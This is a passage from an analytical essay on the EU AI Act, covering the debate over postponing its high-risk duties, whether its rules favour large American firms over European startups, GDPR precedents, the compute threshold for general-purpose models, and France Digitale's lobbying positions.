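Governments disagreed about the postponement. In November 2025 the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, joined Germany in supporting a 12-month pause, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. Spain and the Netherlands objected that a delay would weaken the safeguards before they could work. Civil society organisations interviewed by Hacker and colleagues also warned against reopening or diluting the Act, and wanted legislators to close loopholes instead, especially on biometric surveillance.

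The delay does leave the people the law protects with fewer safeguards. Until December 2027, the Act does not require the provider of ranking software to look for bias in its training data, though discrimination and data protection law still apply. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a system before the new date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. The delay gives companies more time to qualify more products for this exemption.

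The postponement is also a blunt way to help startups, because large companies get the same extra time. Toffaletti had proposed that enforcement only against SMEs be delayed, beginning no earlier than six months after the standards, sandboxes and guidance were ready. Unlike the fixed dates, this would have protected small companies if another standard was late, but it would also have left job applicants without a firm date for their protection.

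Hacker and colleagues supported postponement because companies could not follow standards that did not exist. They were much more sceptical of permanent exemptions based on size because, like the civil society groups, they held that a small provider's system can do as much harm as a large one's. The German AI Association, which supported their study, is an industry group with no obvious interest in that conclusion. The study's evidence is modest, at 15 interviews and a workshop, but the argument does not depend on how many people hold it.

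Instead of exemptions, the study recommended free and confidential consultations with regulators, ready-made documents for common products, shared tools for testing bias, and vouchers towards the cost of assessments. Germany's Federal Network Agency has run an AI service desk for companies since July 2025. The study allowed one distinction by size, a temporary pause in enforcement for SMEs until the standards were finished and companies had had time to apply them.

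## Whether strict rules help American and Chinese competitors

Tordeux Bitker's fear in March 2024 that the Act would benefit American and Chinese competitors could mean three different things. Each would need its own evidence:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Large firms absorb the fixed costs more easily | Large suppliers gain market share once the duties start, and gain more in high-risk uses than in uses the Act leaves alone |
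| Foreign startups develop at home under lighter rules | European startups win their first customers later than before, while foreign rivals arrive with finished products |
| Capital and founders leave Europe | Investment falls or more companies move abroad, compared with similar firms outside the EU |

Nobody can observe most of this yet, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. The evidence so far comes from older laws, what companies did in anticipation of the Act, and the state of the market before it.

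The claim about fixed costs applies to American competitors only where the large firms are American, as they often are. Ifri's *European Startups and Generative AI* describes American companies as dominating the whole chain, from models to cloud infrastructure and distribution. The case for a Chinese advantage is weaker because most of the available evidence is about American companies.

### The Act's reach over foreign companies

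The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell their products in Europe. Tordeux Bitker's colleague Agata Hidalgo, then France Digitale's public affairs lead, discussed the law with three lawyers in LJA Magazine's *IA Act* (2024). She said that an Australian company selling in Europe must comply or give up a market of 450 million people. One of the lawyers, Vanessa Hespel, added that the Act also applies when people use a system's output in the EU. Foreign providers of high-risk systems have the extra task of appointing a representative in the EU.

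In August 2026 the Commission used its powers under the Act for the first time, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked developers of general-purpose models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It also required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. A company that breaks the rules for these models can be fined up to 3% of its annual turnover.

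The same duties can burden small companies more than large ones, because fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Large companies also have more influence on the technical standards. Hidalgo said France Digitale had an employee working on AI standards for two years, in the French standards body and its European counterparts, which most small companies could not afford. She said the best-represented groups there were Microsoft and Huawei. If employees of large companies base a standard on procedures those companies already follow, startups have to change more to comply.

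The claim about lighter rules at home is harder to judge. The Act mostly doesn't apply to research and development until a company tests a system in real conditions or puts it on the market, so a French startup can build its ranking software as freely as an American one. But the American startup can sell to its first customers at home before it has to comply. A French startup could also start in the United States, but it would need contacts and sales staff there. The American startup's head start could be a year or more, which is how long companies told Hacker and colleagues they would need to comply with a single standard.

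China and the United States do have rules on AI, even if they are lighter than the EU's. Hidalgo pointed out that China regulated AI before the EU did, though only with a few articles on generative AI that protect Chinese citizens. Julia Apostle, another lawyer at the round table, noted that the United States had no general federal law on AI but many state laws and bills.

Some foreign technology firms also appear to have delayed AI features in Europe partly because of the Act. The delays give European rivals a little time, but startups that wanted to build on those features have to wait.

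### What happened after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is the closest thing to a test of whether strict rules help American and Chinese competitors. It has applied since May 2018 and, like the AI Act, covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative share, although the law also applied to them.

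This supports the view that equal rules can favour large American firms. But by the end of 2018 the effect had disappeared overall and remained only among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The mechanism also differs from the one in the cost studies, because the websites were customers deciding which suppliers to trust, and small suppliers' compliance spending may have mattered little to that choice.

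The AI Act could have a similar effect. A supermarket chain that worries about its own liability may buy ranking software from a well-known supplier, even if a startup has done all the paperwork. But the startup will have a CE mark to show, and the GDPR had no mandatory equivalent. Renaud Dupupet, legal director of Siemens Energy, told the LJA Magazine round table that a European label could be a useful marketing tool.

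*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture deals in the EU with deals elsewhere. After the GDPR took effect, young technology companies in the EU did worse than their American counterparts in both the number of deals and the money raised. This comparison is better evidence than a fall in European investment alone, because it removes trends common to both sides. But it covers only the short run, and investors who waited to see how the law worked may have come back.

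Neither result gives a figure that applies to the AI Act. The GDPR affected nearly every company with customer data, whereas the AI Act's heavy duties fall on perhaps a quarter of AI startups. The AI Act also gives small firms more relief. For a startup in recruitment or health, the comparison is fairly close, and the GDPR studies make the association's worry plausible. They are much less relevant to a startup with a low-risk product.

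### The dispute over general-purpose models

In 2023 the argument about foreign competition shifted to the models behind products like ChatGPT, which had appeared after the Commission wrote its proposal. Parliament wanted rules for these models. In a March 2023 paper, France Digitale and its allies asked legislators to avoid "adding provisions for every new AI application that stirs up public attention" and to build on the obligations for generative AI that they said were already in the Commission's draft.

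The French government took a similar line. According to AI Business' *France*, the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called Parliament's position "excessive" and said the aim was for Europe to develop its own systems like ChatGPT rather than for foreign ones to establish themselves there. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises a joint paper that France, Germany and Italy circulated on 18 November 2023. The three governments wanted a code of conduct for foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) instead of rules in the Act. Developers would publish technical information about each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, with sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code.

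They reasoned that risk lies in how AI is applied, not in the technology. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French model developer Mistral, had made the same case two days earlier, in remarks that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote. He compared models to the programming language C, which governments allow even though they ban malicious software written in it.

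The comparison works for a model that does little until someone builds a product with it, but it is weaker when a flaw comes from the model's training. If a model has learned to prefer male applicants, every recruitment startup that builds on it inherits the problem, and none of them can inspect the training data. Rules that apply only to uses would leave those startups to find and correct a fault that the model's developer is better placed to fix. Startups therefore have conflicting interests, because a rule that raises Mistral's costs can reduce its customers' costs.

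That may explain why startups disagreed about the result. Fortune (2023) reported that the December 2023 agreement kept binding duties for foundation models in the Act. Victor Botev, co-founder of the AI startup Iris.ai, told Verdict that this was a victory for European startups and that large multinationals alone should never represent Europe's AI sector. But the lobby group Allied for Startups complained in *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023) that the deal differed enormously from the risk-based approach the Commission had promised.

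Hidalgo gave France Digitale's mixed verdict on the final law at the 2024 round table. She called the exemption for systems with a listed use but no significant risk "une belle victoire" (a fine victory). She had doubts about the rules for general-purpose models, where she thought the legislators had replaced the risk-based approach with substantial transparency duties and vague criteria.

Critics thought the three governments were repeating an industry argument. Agnès Callamard, secretary general of Amnesty International, urged them in Amnesty International's *EU* (2023) not to give in to claims that the Act would curb innovation. The United States had also warned that the law would hurt smaller European companies and benefit only large ones, according to TNW (2023). That warning is close to Tordeux Bitker's argument, but it came from a government whose companies would have to comply with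 the law.

Large companies have opposed the rules too. The trade group CCIA, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, objected to the December deal, Fortune reported. In July 2025, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mistral asked the EU for a pause, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). This opposition is some evidence that the Act doesn't simply favor big firms, but it doesn't settle the question, because a company can dislike a cost and still gain from it if the same cost hurts smaller rivals more.

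Mistral's partnership with Microsoft complicates the argument that Europe needed to protect Mistral. News of the partnership emerged in February 2024, two months after the deal. Euronews reported that it shocked some people in the EU, because France had sought concessions for companies like Mistral. Max von Thun, who found the rules for the largest models too weak, thought the EU could not deal with the risks of AI without first addressing the power of the companies that develop it. In his view, lighter rules for a European developer achieve little if it depends on a large American company for money or customers. Giskard's founder, by contrast, expected the checks on the largest models to build trust.

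### The compute threshold

The legislators did try to put the heaviest duties on the biggest developers, by setting the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model by multiplying three things: six operations, the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to

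6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24,

which is just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens the total is 1.2 × 10^25, and the extra duties apply unless the developer can show that its model does not pose such a risk.

Tordeux Bitker criticised this approach in June 2025, on the panel *Regulation vs. Attractivity* at the VivaTech trade fair. The automatic transcript does not label the speakers, but the passage comes directly after the moderator calls on "Marianne". She recalled that 20 years earlier, families shared an hour of internet access. A legislator at that time, she said, might have regulated anyone with unlimited access, a threshold that would have been meaningless two years later. She argued that the internet changed because so many different kinds of people used it, and concluded that regulation has to adapt to a constantly changing market.

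A threshold set at a fixed number of operations can become outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies may exceed a threshold that legislators meant for the largest ones. Developers may also find better training methods that let them build a powerful model while staying below it. Only the first change would hurt startups. The threshold currently favours most of them, since few train models with close to that many operations.

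The Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it, which answers part of her objection. But Hidalgo also objected to that flexibility. She called thresholds based on computing power "pas durable" (not sustainable), then said it was worrying that the Commission could later add other criteria that companies could not foresee. The association's two complaints conflict, because a rule that adapts to the market is less predictable than a fixed one. Developers can at least estimate the number of operations before training starts.

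### Finance, markets and political will

At VivaTech, the moderator suggested that foreign firms had come to dominate because Europe went 20 years without regulating technology. One speaker disagreed, saying "we lacked money, we lacked financing" and adding that Europe had also lacked the will to create champions. The transcript doesn't name the speaker here, but it is almost certainly Tordeux Bitker, since the other two panellists had just spoken or replied immediately afterwards.

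She denied that *too little* regulation had caused the problem, but did not say that strict regulation does no harm. However, she did not name rules among the causes. Earlier on the panel, she described regulation as a tool that can help startups, alongside finance, talent and public purchasing. Her example was competition law, which can open a market to new search engines and language models. Later she said Europe should stop adding digital rules for now, let the market grow and see whether anything was missing. She also thought it would be impossible to scrap the existing rules.

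Maya Noël made a similar argument to the Assemblée nationale inquiry in April 2026. She attributed Europe's dependence mainly to a lack of European products rather than a lack of rules, and her opening account of the causes did not mention the AI Act. The first cause she gave was public money. The American federal government spent nearly $200 billion on research and development in 2023, she said, compared with 127 billion for the EU and its member states together. About 30% of American public procurement was open to foreign suppliers, compared with 80% in Europe.

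Some of her figures also predate any effect the Act could have had. European companies' share of the cloud market fell from 27% in 2017 to 16% in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the law. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, reports that the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI in 2023, compared with $68 billion for the United States and $15 billion for China. The proposal was public by then and may have discouraged some investors, but it could hardly account for a gap of that size. Csernatoni blames scarce capital, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure far more than regulation. Still, she accepts that Europe's reputation for strict rules deters founders and investors, whether or not it is deserved.

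Mistral, the best-known French case, raised €400 million in the same week as the December 2023 agreement on the AI Act, according to DataEthics' *How the EU Became World Champion in Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, so its case does not show capital leaving Europe. But the American firm Andreessen Horowitz was among the investors, and the article warns that such investors may ask a company to move its legal headquarters to the United States.

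Tordeux Bitker told the VivaTech audience that the brain drain from France had stopped and that engineers were returning after internships in the United States. She thought this progress was fragile, but she attributed the danger to cuts to research funding in French budgets.

Noël did argue that one rule would drive companies away. A bill adopted by the French Senate would have made AI companies prove that they had not used protected works. She told the inquiry that developers would respond by training their models outside France and avoiding French works. She objected that the rule would apply in only one country, and she wanted the EU to deal with the matter instead. Her objection does not extend to the AI Act, which applies across the EU and covers AI products sold there wherever they were developed. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked what use a French model would be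 if it copied the American disregard for copyright. Noël replied that authors should be paid, perhaps from a levy on AI developers that France Digitale had proposed in December 2024.

### France Digitale and the large technology companies

France Digitale warns about American competition, but its members cannot easily keep their distance from American companies. More than 70% of members say they depend on American products, according to an annual survey that Noël cited at the hearing. She also said the association's work includes connecting members with large corporate customers, but did not say which companies take part.

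Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, pressed Noël on cloud credits, the free computing that large cloud companies offer to startups. He said he had checked that several medical startups that publicly defended Amazon's cloud service had received its credits. He asked whether France Digitale had lobbied the finance ministry to weaken a proposed limit on such credits. Noël, under oath, said it had not. She called the credits anticompetitive and said they locked companies in, but added that it was difficult to confront a supplier one depends on.

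This dependence gives the association reasons to argue both for and against strict rules. Its members that provide cloud services gain when regulators act against Amazon or Microsoft, but many of its other members would lose free services. Noël told the inquiry that France Digitale had campaigned for the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, and that their enforcement was unsatisfactory. She accused Google of constantly favouring its own services. Latombe complained that she wanted regulation applied "seulement dans un sens" (only in one direction).
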